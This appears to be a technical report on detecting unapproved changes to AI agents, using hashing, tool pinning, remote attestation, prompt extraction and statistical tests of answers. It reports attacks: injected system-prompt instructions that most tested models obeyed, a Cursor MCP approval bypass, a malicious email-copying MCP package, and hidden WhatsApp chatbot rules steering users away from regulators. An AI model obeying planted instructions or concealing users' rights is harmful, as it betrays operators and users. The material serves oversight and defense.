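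A check before every call can also miss a change if the harness hashes the prompt file and then reopens it to send it, because someone could replace the file in between. To prevent this, the harness should read the file once, hash that copy in memory, and send the same copy to the model. Hashing a 20-page prompt should take well under a millisecond, while the model usually takes seconds to answer, so checking every call adds little delay.

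The weakness of this method is that the harness checks itself, so someone who can edit the harness can remove the check. An hourly comparison from a separate machine, under an account that the harness's developers do not control, would detect the edit. The two methods work well together.

The bank also has to decide what happens when the hashes differ. If the harness refuses to run, a corrected typo could stop all lending until someone approves the new text. If it only sends an alert, the assistant keeps processing applications with the edited prompt until someone responds. Refusing is more practical if the bank's software installs a new prompt and its signed baseline in one step, because approved edits then never cause a mismatch.

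### What KYA catches and what it misses

KYA alerts the operator when the hash of the current definition differs from the approved hash. It looks up the stored definition, compares it with the current one field by field, and sends a list of the changed fields to a person for review. In Quadri's illustration, the hash stays the same for 17 days. On day 18, someone edits the system prompt without review, the hash changes, and the operator gets an alert.

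This is an example of how the software should work, not a measurement from a real deployment. Quadri tested version history and change detection on four database systems, and both passed. The tests show that the feature runs, but not how many alerts it would produce in a busy company or how often people would approve them without reading them.

The hash cannot detect changes in the provider's model, the tools' data or the retrieved documents, so Quadri recommends monitoring the agent's behavior for these. KYA also does not protect against administrators who collude with each other.

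KYA has a separate check for mismatches between a setting and practice. An operator might configure an agent for "hybrid" supervision, with people involved in some decisions, while the agent runs on its own 90% of the time. The hash would still match because the definition has not changed. KYA records the supervision that took place on each run and flags an agent whose record does not fit its setting. For the loan assistant, this could reveal that underwriters had stopped reviewing the cases they were supposed to approve.

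### What the Agent Trust Infrastructure tests measured

Nguyen and Husain built a system that refuses a request if the agent's configuration does not match the approved one. They tested it on simulated universities whose admissions, financial aid and other offices each had an agent. In one test, they added a hidden instruction to an agent's system prompt. They ran this attack on five language models with five wordings, three times each, and a panel of AI judges decided whether it had been stopped.

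Checking the prompt's hash stopped the attack every time. Without a check, the attack failed in 27% of the 67 usable runs, because the model refused to follow the added instruction. The models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones might refuse at a different rate. But operators can't count on a model to resist a bad system prompt, since these models followed the added instruction in most runs.

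The 100% result follows from the design. Before calling the model, the program hashes the current prompt and compares the result with the approved hash. Because the researchers had changed the prompt, the hashes differed and the program refused the request. The model never ran, so neither the choice of model nor the wording of the attack could affect the result. The tests confirm that the researchers connected the parts correctly, but they don't show what share of harmful edits the check would stop in a real company.

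The check accepts any edit that someone has approved. Anthropic's 25-word limit for Claude Code had passed weeks of testing, so the hash of the prompt containing it would have been approved, and the check would have passed while the agent did worse work. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 skipped the review. A check that required a reviewer's signature could have blocked that edit, if the employee could not also sign the prompt or turn off the check.

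Two other tests by Nguyen and Husain help show where a configuration check is useful. In one, they secretly replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The system refused the swap every time with the check, but nothing stopped it without one, because the substitute did the job. In the other, they hid instructions in the data that an agent read, which left the configuration unchanged. The full system stopped 52% of these attacks, compared with 51% without it.

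The prototype also has gaps that a bank would need to close. It checks an agent once, when a request first enters the simulated network, but not the other agents the request reaches later. The check runs in the same process as the agent and relies on what the host computer reports, so someone who controls the computer could falsify it. Hardware attestation could make that harder, but the prototype does not include it.

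The program's check of tools is weaker still. It identifies an approved tool by the names of its function and module. This caught the poisoned search tool every time in the tests, but an edit to the code inside an approved function would leave both names the same and pass the check.

### Tools that change after approval

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had a similar problem in 2025. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) explains how Cursor approved tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to other software. A file in each project lists each tool's name, the command to run and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each tool the first time it appeared, but attached the approval only to the name.

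An attacker who could edit a shared project could therefore add a tool with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command without asking again. The researchers used this to take control of a test machine, and their code ran every time the user opened the project. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, an attacker who could write files on the user's computer could do the same.

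The researchers reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix on July 29. The release notes did not list the fix, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a tool's entry, even an added space, now requires a new approval. This check is stricter than a comparison of canonical forms, which would ignore a space between fields. It occasionally prompts users unnecessarily, and users who see many of these prompts may start to approve them without looking.

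Approving an entry may not cover everything the entry runs. If the command starts a script stored in another file, someone could edit the script without changing the entry, so the operator has to hash the script as well.

Attackers can also use a tool's normal updates. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email, was secretly copying every message to its developer's server. The developer had taken genuine code from Postmark, an email delivery company, and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an extra address. Postmark confirmed it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP tool on npm.

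According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version only two days later, and people downloaded it 1,643 times. Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using it, based on a guess that a fifth of downloads led to active use. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but the versions people had already installed kept copying emails.

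Comparing the tool's description with the baseline would probably not have caught the change. To the agent, it was still a tool that sent email, and the emails still arrived. The operator needed to compare the tool's code with the baseline.

The usual defense is pinning, which means fixing a tool to one approved version so that it cannot update itself. The simplest way to pin a tool is to put an exact version number, such as 1.0.15, in the settings instead of requesting the newest version. Also recording a hash of the package's contents is safer, because a version number is only a label that the publisher chooses. The installer then rejects any package that does not match the hash. An operator who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line.

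Pinning also protects against an attack on a genuine supplier. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists as malicious three versions of the MCP tool from Postman, an unrelated software company. These versions date from a November 2025 attack that compromised many npm packages. Checking that the package came from Postman would not have kept the malicious code out, but pinning it to an earlier version would have.

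A pin preserves whatever the operator approved, including any flaws. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious line. Pinned tools also miss security fixes until somebody updates them. The bank therefore needs a person or program to regularly examine what changed in new versions, test the agent with them, and then record the new hashes in the baseline.

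Pinning works only for code that the bank runs itself. The credit-bureau lookup probably runs on the bureau's computers, and the bureau can change it at any time. Each time the harness connects, the bank can hash the tool's name, description and list of inputs to detect changes, such as a new instruction to the model in the description. It can also call the tool directly with a fictitious test applicant, if the bureau offers one, and compare the reply with the one recorded on the day of the verification. This test could reveal that the lookup had started to omit missed payments, even if its description had not changed.

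## Showing outsiders which prompt is running

The comparisons described so far convince only people who trust the operator. Suppose the bank had bought its loan assistant from a software vendor, and the vendor reported every morning that the hash of the system prompt matched the approved one. The bank could not tell whether the vendor had computed that hash from the prompt in use, from an old copy, or not at all. The vendor could offer better evidence, ranging from a published prompt to a statement signed by secure hardware. Users can also try to extract the prompt from the agent without the operator's help.

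### Published prompts

After the unauthorized edit of May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. GitHub keeps earlier versions, so readers can see which lines xAI has added or removed. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the first published versions as mostly technical instructions, with no sign of an attempt to influence what Grok said. xAI had presumably removed the unauthorized edit before publishing the prompts.

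Later changes to Grok's prompt were more informative because they showed outsiders what xAI thought had gone wrong. *Οδηγίες συστήματος* (in.gr, 2026), a Greek news report on system prompts, describes two of them. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI removed a line that told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI also responded to complaints that Grok based its answers on Elon Musk's posts by instructing it not to rely on the views of Musk or xAI when a user asks for its own opinion on a disputed political question.

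Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps in dated release notes since August 2024. The notes cover the web and mobile apps, not agents that other companies build on Claude with their own prompts. In 2025, the published prompts also left out the instructions for tools such as web search. Readers can't easily tell whether the latest entry is current, because a missing update looks the same as a period without changes.

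No technical mechanism ensures that a published prompt matches the one on the company's servers. The company might forget to publish an update, try a different prompt on some of its users, or use a harness that adds paragraphs later. An employee who edits the live prompt without a review is also unlikely to publish the edit. Publication is still useful because it commits the company to a particular text. If someone later finds a different prompt in use, the company has to explain the difference.

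### Prompts that users extract

Users can often persuade a chatbot to reproduce its system prompt. In May 2026, in.gr reported that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic AI hobbyist, had collected the prompts of the most popular chatbots, which ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words. A rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, forbids it to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added the rule after users noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

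An extracted prompt is weaker evidence than a copy of the prompt file. The chatbot generates the text as it would any other answer, so it may skip a paragraph or invent a rule. The simplest check is to repeat the extraction in several new conversations. The wording should stay nearly the same if the prompt is real and would probably vary if it is invented. But if the model's training data included an older prompt, the chatbot could consistently repeat that outdated text.

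Matching prompts from different people help show that the text is real only if those people worked independently. In *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp*, rizi85 describes using simple techniques to get the prompt of WhatsApp's general assistant. A prompt that elifuzz collected contains identical passages. Either both extracted the same real text or one copied the other.

The text that rizi85 obtained included the user's country, so it differs between users even when the prompt hasn't been edited. Anyone using extraction to look for changes should compare the texts line by line and ignore fields like this one. A new line that appears every time the extraction is repeated is fairly good evidence of an edit. A missing line is weaker evidence, because the model may have skipped it or the operator may have told the model to keep it secret. The operator can also block the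 extraction technique at any time.

### Public logs of approved versions

A company that publishes its own prompts can later alter the record of past versions. An append-only log, which people can add to but not edit, makes this much harder if someone else keeps it. Before the loan assistant's vendor put a new prompt into use, it would send the prompt's hash to the log keeper, who would date and sign the entry. The prompt could stay secret, because nobody can reconstruct a long text from its hash. If the vendor later told the bank that it had not approved a new prompt since March, the bank could check the log for newer entries.

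The log keeper could still cheat by showing the bank one list and an auditor another. Many logs address this with a Merkle tree. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Altering any entry changes the final hash, so the bank and the auditor can compare final hashes to check that they have the same log. The tree also allows a short proof that an entry is in the log, about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

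A log records the prompts the vendor registered, but the vendor's servers might be running something else. An employee who skips the review can skip the log as well. To prevent this, the person or device that sends data to the agent must be able to refuse a server whose prompt is not in the log.

### How secure hardware identifies what it has loaded

Remote attestation makes such a refusal possible. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a server whose contents the server's own administrators are not supposed to be able to read or alter. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, explains how this works with processors from the chipmaker AMD. In simplified form, the steps are:

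1. Each processor contains a unique secret. A security processor inside the chip combines the secret with the version numbers of the chip's low-level software to make a signing key, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the isolated environment starts, the security processor hashes the first software to load. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The first layer of software contains the expected hash of the next layer and checks it before loading it. Later layers check the application and its files.
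4. A user's phone connects and sends a random number. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys. The security processor then signs a report that covers the measurement, the random number and the new public key.
5. The phone checks AMD's certificate, the signature and the random number. It also checks that the log keeper has signed the hashes of the software and files. If any check fails, the phone sends no data.

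The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The public key in the report stops the operator from showing the phone a report from an approved server and then sending the phone's data to another one.

The phone can do all this without trusting the operator's staff. But the measurement and the checks based on it cover only what the designers chose to include, so they cover an AI agent's system prompt only if the designers included it.

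### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In *11th June 2024*, Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software of every production version and list each one in a tamper-proof, append-only log. According to Apple's description, reposted by a user on ComputerBase, the device encrypts the key to each request so that only servers running a listed release can use it to read the request.

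Researchers can also examine the releases. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that check the log's consistency, download the software for each entry and run it on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The tools run demonstration models, so researchers can use them to study how the server software works but not how Apple's production models would answer.

Apple promises that the attestation includes all code on the server. A system prompt is text that the code reads, so whether the promise covers the prompt depends on where Apple keeps it. If the prompt is part of the published software, changing one word produces a new measurement, and the new version has to appear in the log before any device will accept it. If the phone sends the prompt with each request, the prompt belongs to the phone's software and the server's measurement doesn't cover it.

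Third, the server might read the prompt from settings that Apple can change at runtime. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out loading additional software at runtime to give Apple's staff more access, but a prompt is not software in that sense. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, includes an appendix on services that read settings that can be updated at runtime. A prompt stored in such settings could change without a new release, unless Apple measures those settings separately.

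Apple's announcement of the system raised similar doubts about its AI parts. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary by a security company, cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who found it unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release for inspection. Trail of Bits had also developed an attack that replaces a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as the server loads the model. A measurement that covered the program but not the model file could miss such a swap.

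Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect users' data, and it can do this without revealing what prompt the model receives. An auditor who wanted to use it for evidence about the prompt would first have to find out where the prompt is.

### Meta's log of prompt hashes

The attestation for Meta's Private Processing, which can summarize a user's WhatsApp messages on Meta's servers, covers the system prompt. The servers check each prompt against a signed log entry before loading it separately from the main software. They include that entry in the attestation, so the user's phone can check it before sending any messages. *The Day the Provider* describes a text-only chat with Meta AI that also relies on trusted execution environments.

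The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a summary of an independent security review, confirms that the log holds hashes of prompts. Meta's paper lists 12 categories of entry, including separate ones for prompts, models and a list of trending topics. Outsiders can ask Cloudflare for the latest entries and the times Meta submitted them. A new entry in the prompt category would show that Meta had registered a new prompt, and when, but not what it had changed.

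Meta plans to let eligible researchers examine the programs, but it classes models and system prompts as private. The scope of NCC Group's review did include the prompt templates, both for the model that writes the summaries and for a second model that checks them. For the loan assistant, an auditor could similarly read the vendor's prompt under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its hash. The bank's software could then refuse any server whose attested prompt had a different hash. The bank would know it was using the prompt the auditor had read, without having seen the text itself.

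Users can also check an extracted prompt against the logged hashes. If its hash matches an entry in the log, the text is exact to the last character. This works only if the company hashed the plain text of the prompt, without user-specific details. A competitor could use the same method to test guesses about a short prompt. A company can prevent that by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and keeping the string secret.

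A phone using Private Processing accepts any prompt that is in the right category, has a valid signature, has not expired and is not on Meta's list of withdrawn versions. The check would therefore not stop Meta from going back to an older prompt that still met these conditions, unless the phone accepted only one approved hash.

The log also requires more trust in Cloudflare than a Merkle tree would. Meta's paper describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party", so outsiders do not have a single final hash to compare. If Cloudflare signed an entry but left it off the public list, phones would still accept the entry.

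An independent review found more direct ways around the attestation. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found in 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used a setting in that file to load code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have looked valid. An agent's reasoning effort could change unnoticed in the same way if the vendor kept that setting in an unmeasured file.

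Another issue was that the attestation report contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one server could have saved its report and keys and then used them indefinitely to impersonate an approved server. Meta now includes one and also restricts what the settings file can contain. It fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why.

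### Instructions hidden in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026 outsiders found some of the instructions for a different WhatsApp system, its customer support chatbot, in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages. Browsers do not display the instructions, but anyone who opens the page's source can read them. Meta had not published them deliberately, and nobody had extracted them from the chatbot.

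Saltman (2026) describes the discovery in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*. He founded Redact, which sells tools for deleting personal data, so he benefits from attention to the subject. Redact noticed the hidden text on October 8, then read and saved all 545 pages linked from the help center. It found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

Most of the blocks were routine. Clubic's *WhatsApp masquait dans ses pages d'aide des instructions* mentions some with instructions to explain a term or refer the user to another page. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) describes one on how to respond to users who say they are deaf, and another with instructions not to mention features that were not yet public.

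Two blocks conflicted with what WhatsApp tells its users elsewhere. One concerned people who cannot delete their account because they have lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 days in the US, and was not to recommend contacting a data protection authority. The other barred the chatbot from referring to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR whenever a user mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit, even if the user had brought up those laws. In its privacy policy for Europe, WhatsApp tells people that they can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this right.

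WhatsApp told *Wired* that the text consisted of instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had made it appear on the pages. The company also said it did not want its chatbots to give legal advice. This could explain the block about lawsuits, but it explains the other one less well, since telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice.

The two blocks were still on the pages at 21:40 UTC on October 15. By 02:08 on October 18, all 102 were gone. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of public web pages, has a version of the account deletion page from October 9 with the hidden text and one from October 18 without it, so readers can confirm the change without trusting Redact or WhatsApp. The archive served as a rough append-only log, but it can do this only for text on public pages.

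WhatsApp removed the instructions from the pages, but that doesn't show whether the chatbot still receives them. The company described their appearance on the pages as the bug, so it might have moved them somewhere outsiders can't see. According to Infobae, WhatsApp's spokesperson did not say how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read it. The text alone also doesn't show how the support chatbot answered people.

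The case shows that a published system prompt may omit important instructions. In this case, the instructions were attached to individual help articles, and the chatbot probably received them along with the articles. If so, Meta could have published the chatbot's main prompt, logged its hash and attested to it without revealing the rule about regulators. For the loan assistant, the bank would need the attestation to cover the vendor's help texts, policies and other reference documents, as well as the prompt. An auditor would also have to read the exact text the model receives, since the visible version of a page may be incomplete.

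### Costs and limits of attestation

Remote attestation requires the operator's cooperation. The bank cannot impose it on a vendor whose software runs on ordinary servers, though it could make attestation a condition of the contract. Attestation also takes considerable work. NCC Group's review of the message summary service alone took 115 person-days, and Trail of Bits still found serious problems in the wider system. The protection also makes faults harder to diagnose. Meta (2025), for example, forbids remote access to the protected environment and lets only approved types of log entry leave it.

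A vendor may also be unable to attest to the whole agent. If the loan assistant calls a commercial model through another company's endpoint, the vendor's hardware can measure the prompt and harness but not the model. The model's provider would have to offer its own attestation, and the vendor's software would have to check it before sending each loan application.

Outsiders who inspect published software need to be able to rebuild it and get the same hash. Otherwise they can't be sure that the measured program was built from the source code they read. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

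Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker. The phone accepts a report because AMD has certified the key that signed it, so someone who stole a valid key could sign false reports. AMD's protection is not meant to cover some attacks, including certain ways of inferring secrets from how a program uses shared memory. Meta acknowledges that the memory on its Nvidia chips and some of the connections between them are unencrypted. Attacks on these would probably require physical access and special equipment, so they are a greater concern when outsiders distrust the operator.

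Like a matching hash, a valid attestation does not show that the agent works well or that it will ignore malicious instructions in a file it reads. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of malicious instructions by monitoring the agent's actions. A bank with an attested loan assistant would still need to test its decisions. If the vendor offers no attestation, the bank has little to go on except the assistant's answers.

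## Testing from outside whether an agent's answers have changed

An outsider can check for changes by sending the same questions on two dates and testing whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. This test needs statistics even when the model's randomness is turned down. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to several companies' endpoints for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models, probably because of differences in software and in how graphics chips round numbers.

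### A permutation test by hand

Suppose an auditor asks the loan assistant to explain its decision on one application, four times on the day of the verification and four times today, then counts the words in each answer.

| Date | Words in each answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the verification | 112, 118, 121, 129 | 120 |
| Today | 96, 104, 109, 115 | 106 |

Today's answers are 14 words shorter on average. A permutation test, like the earlier one on ten loan decisions, counts how many of the 70 ways to divide the eight answer lengths into two groups of four give averages that differ by at least 14 words.

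Putting the four longest answers (115, 118, 121 and 129 words) in one group gives a difference of 15.5 words. The actual division by date gives 14, and the next largest difference is 12.5. Each division has a mirror image with the two dates swapped, so 4 of the 70 divisions give a difference of at least 14 words in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 5.7%, just above the 5% cutoff.

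The auditor can get the missing evidence from a second question. Suppose its answers had 60, 64, 66 and 70 words on the first day and have 41, 45, 48 and 54 today. The auditor shuffles each question's answers separately, because mixing long answers to one question with short answers to another would add noise. This gives 70 × 70 = 4,900 combinations. Only 4 of them produce a combined difference as large as the real one, so the p-value falls to 0.08%.

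With ten answers from each of two dates, the answers to a single question can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so in practice a program tries about 1,000 random divisions. The same procedure works with any measure of difference, of which word count is the simplest.

### Comparing what the answers mean

Word counts can miss an edit that changes what the agent recommends but not how long it takes to explain it. Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues published in 2025, compares the meaning of the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe how it works:

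1. The auditor sends each question several times to both systems.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A program averages the lists for each system and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they don't.
4. The program shuffles the answers to each question between the two systems and computes the similarity again, many times over.
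5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the real one, or lower.

Levin's team designed the test to detect whether another company was using a copied system prompt, so the reference is a system running the known prompt. An auditor with the loan assistant's approved prompt and access to the same model could use the test this way. Kröger and Barkett instead used the chatbot's own earlier answers as the reference, which requires no copy of the prompt.

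Two experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 varied only the system prompt. The edits added a religious belief or a belief in a conspiracy theory to a short prompt, and the model then answered five general questions about religion or politics. The conspiracy prompts also included an instruction not to mention the belief. The test detected 407 of the 417 edited prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons where the prompt was the same.

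With Grok 4's much longer published prompt, the test detected the edited version in all 37 comparisons and raised no false alarms in the 13 comparisons without an edit. All 37 used the same edit, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook. The result is repeatable, but it may not apply to other edits of that prompt.

Levin's team detected much smaller edits. According to Kröger and Barkett, even typing errors in a system prompt could shift the answers enough for the test to detect. This is not always helpful, since correcting a typo could set off an alarm. The test could also miss some small edits. If someone changed the loan assistant's debt limit from 40% to 45% of income, the answers might change only for applicants whose debt falls between the two limits.

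An auditor could see a large shift in an agent's answers after a harmless change of tone. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 answers from four families of models to develop a test for copied prompts. The test scored a real copy above an unrelated prompt 87.6% of the time when the original and the suspected copy ran on the same model, and 72.5% of the time on average when they ran on different models. On one task with short, structured answers, the figure was 97.8%, but it fell to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, after the researchers added one sentence to the copy asking for a formal tone.

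### Comparing answers character by character

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether companies that rent out Meta's Llama models run them as Meta published them. Their test lines up two answers to the same question and counts the positions where both have the same character or token. It then combines the averages over many pairs:

```
difference = average match within the first set
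           + average match within the second set
           − 2 × average match between the sets
```

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of answers by adding the average number of matching positions within each set and subtracting twice the average between sets. If both sets come from the same source, answers match about as well between sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. If answers match in 30 positions on average within each set but only 22 between sets, the MMD is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16.

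In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, ten times each. They tried to detect watermarks (hidden patterns in the text) and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money). The median detection rate was 77.4%, but it depended heavily on the model. The test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B every time but an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. More answers can help a lot. In a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, collecting 50 answers per question instead of 10 raised the detection rate for 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 30% to 96%.

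The researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers in July and August 2024, using Meta's published weights on their own machines as the reference. They found that 11 gave different answers, including all four from Amazon and all four from Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed, but the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

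A difference did not always mean worse answers. On a set of coding problems, Perplexity's version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 6%, compared with 67% for the reference. Fireworks' version also tested as different from the reference, but it solved 68%.

Comparing characters by position also makes the test sensitive to formatting, because one missing character at the start shifts all the others. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, had this problem with a Mistral 7B endpoint that left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test reported a difference every time before they restored the space, and 21% of the time afterward.

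### Comparing word counts and tone

Comparing simple features of the text avoids this problem but requires more answers. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured features such as word count, the share of long words and how positive the text sounds. They compared each feature using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the word-count example above, three of today's four answers have 111 words or fewer and none of the first day's do, so the gap is 75 percentage points. For reference, an auditor needs only a set of earlier answers from the same endpoint.

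Most of these experiments compared five older OpenAI models with one another, and OpenAI had retired four of the five by January 2024. Word count distinguished the models about as well as more complicated features did.

In one experiment that varied the system prompt instead, Llama 3 70B wrote 3,000 fictional book reviews with its normal prompt and 3,000 more with an extra line telling it to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." The individual reviews looked normal, but the extra line lowered their average sentiment score from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The p-value was so small that a few hundred reviews per version would probably have been enough to detect the change.

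A line about being the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test detected both one-line edits, but the direction of the shift was a poor guide to the new line's content.

### Comparing with a trusted copy of the model

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test requires the auditor to run a trusted copy of the model locally, so it works only for models whose weights are published. The auditor sends each of 100 questions once to the endpoint and 100 times to the copy, then uses the copy to score every answer by how predictable its tokens are. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 of the copy's 100 answers to the same question, its rank is 0.37.

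If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from even spacing:

```
ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²
```

Here n is the number of questions and rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank. With four questions, ranks of 0.12, 0.40, 0.61 and 0.90 give a value of 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.82, 0.91 and 0.97 give 0.64, because the endpoint's answers all score unusually high.

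Zhu and colleagues mostly varied the model, but they also tried three hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. They varied the share of requests that included each prompt from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rates over that range. With the same number of requests to the endpoint, the rank-based test averaged 86% to 90% and the MMD test averaged 75% to 82%. These were drastic edits, so the results are little evidence of how well either test would detect a single changed sentence. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

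Harmless hardware differences can also raise the false-alarm rate. When the researchers ran the same models on another type of graphics chip, the rank-based test reported a change 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%, although both used a 5% cutoff.

If the loan assistant ran on an open-weight model, an auditor could use this test to look for prompt edits by giving the approved prompt to the local copy. With a closed commercial model, the auditor would have to use one of the other tests.

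### Prompt changes and model changes

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed, and all of them used models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Study | Reference | Answers collected | What the researchers changed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kröger and Barkett | Earlier answers | Several to each of 5 questions | System prompt only | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini (2024); Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 (2025) |
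| Gao and colleagues | Published weights | 10 to each of 25 questions | Model and sampling temperature, not the system prompt | Mainly Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B (2024) |
| Dima and colleagues | Earlier answers | 3,000 per prompt; up to 22,000 per model | Mostly the model; system prompt in one experiment | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models (2022–23); Llama 3 70B (2024) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Trusted local copy | 1 to each of 100 questions, plus 100 local answers to each | Mostly the model; three drastic system prompts | Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B (2024) |

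Gao and colleagues measured a 77.4% detection rate for quantization and watermarks, so an auditor can't use that figure to estimate how likely the test is to catch a new line in a system prompt.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by adding system prompts to five open-weight models and changing nothing else. The MMD test reported a change in 67% of cases and the rank-based test in 53%. Wang and colleagues count these as false alarms because they want to know whether a provider has swapped the model. For an auditor looking for prompt edits, the same results are correct detections, and the tests missed 33% and 47% of the edits respectively. The MMD test did better than the rank-based test, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. The two teams used different prompts and different numbers of answers, which might explain the difference.

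AgentProv's test records which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well. With 50 answers in each of 20 situations, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models but detected an added system prompt only 7% of the time. It is therefore good at detecting a swapped model but poor at detecting an edited prompt.

Added text may also show up in the token count. Some endpoints report how many input tokens they processed, and Wang and colleagues used this figure to find providers that insert prompts. If a loan application that used to count as 412 tokens now counts as 431, someone has probably added a sentence to the prompt. But changing "40%" to "45%" would probably leave the count the same.

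All these tests require at least dozens of answers, and often hundreds or thousands. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make frequent checks cheaper, while *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with the false alarms that build up when an auditor repeats a test.

### Changes that affect few questions

An edit that affects only a few questions barely shifts the answers as a whole. Suppose a new instruction changes the loan assistant's answer to one application in 1,000. The probability that n randomly chosen applications include none of the affected ones is 0.999ⁿ. To get that down to 5%, and so have a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once, the auditor needs about 2,995 applications:

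```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995
```

The auditor would then have perhaps one changed answer among thousands of normal ones and would still have to recognize it. A statistical test needs several changed answers. Suppose the edit makes the assistant recommend a particular broker, which it never did before. If nothing had changed, each such recommendation would be equally likely to appear on either date, so the probability of all of them falling on the same date would be about 6% for five recommendations and about 3% (2 in 64) for six. With a 5% cutoff, the auditor therefore needs six, and has to send about 10,500 applications on each date for a 95% chance of getting them.

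An auditor who can guess whom an edit might affect needs far fewer questions if they choose them deliberately. Fifty applications from self-employed people would be much more likely to reveal a new rule about self-employment than 50 random ones. Random questions are still useful for finding edits that nobody thought to look for.

### Changes that reach part of the traffic

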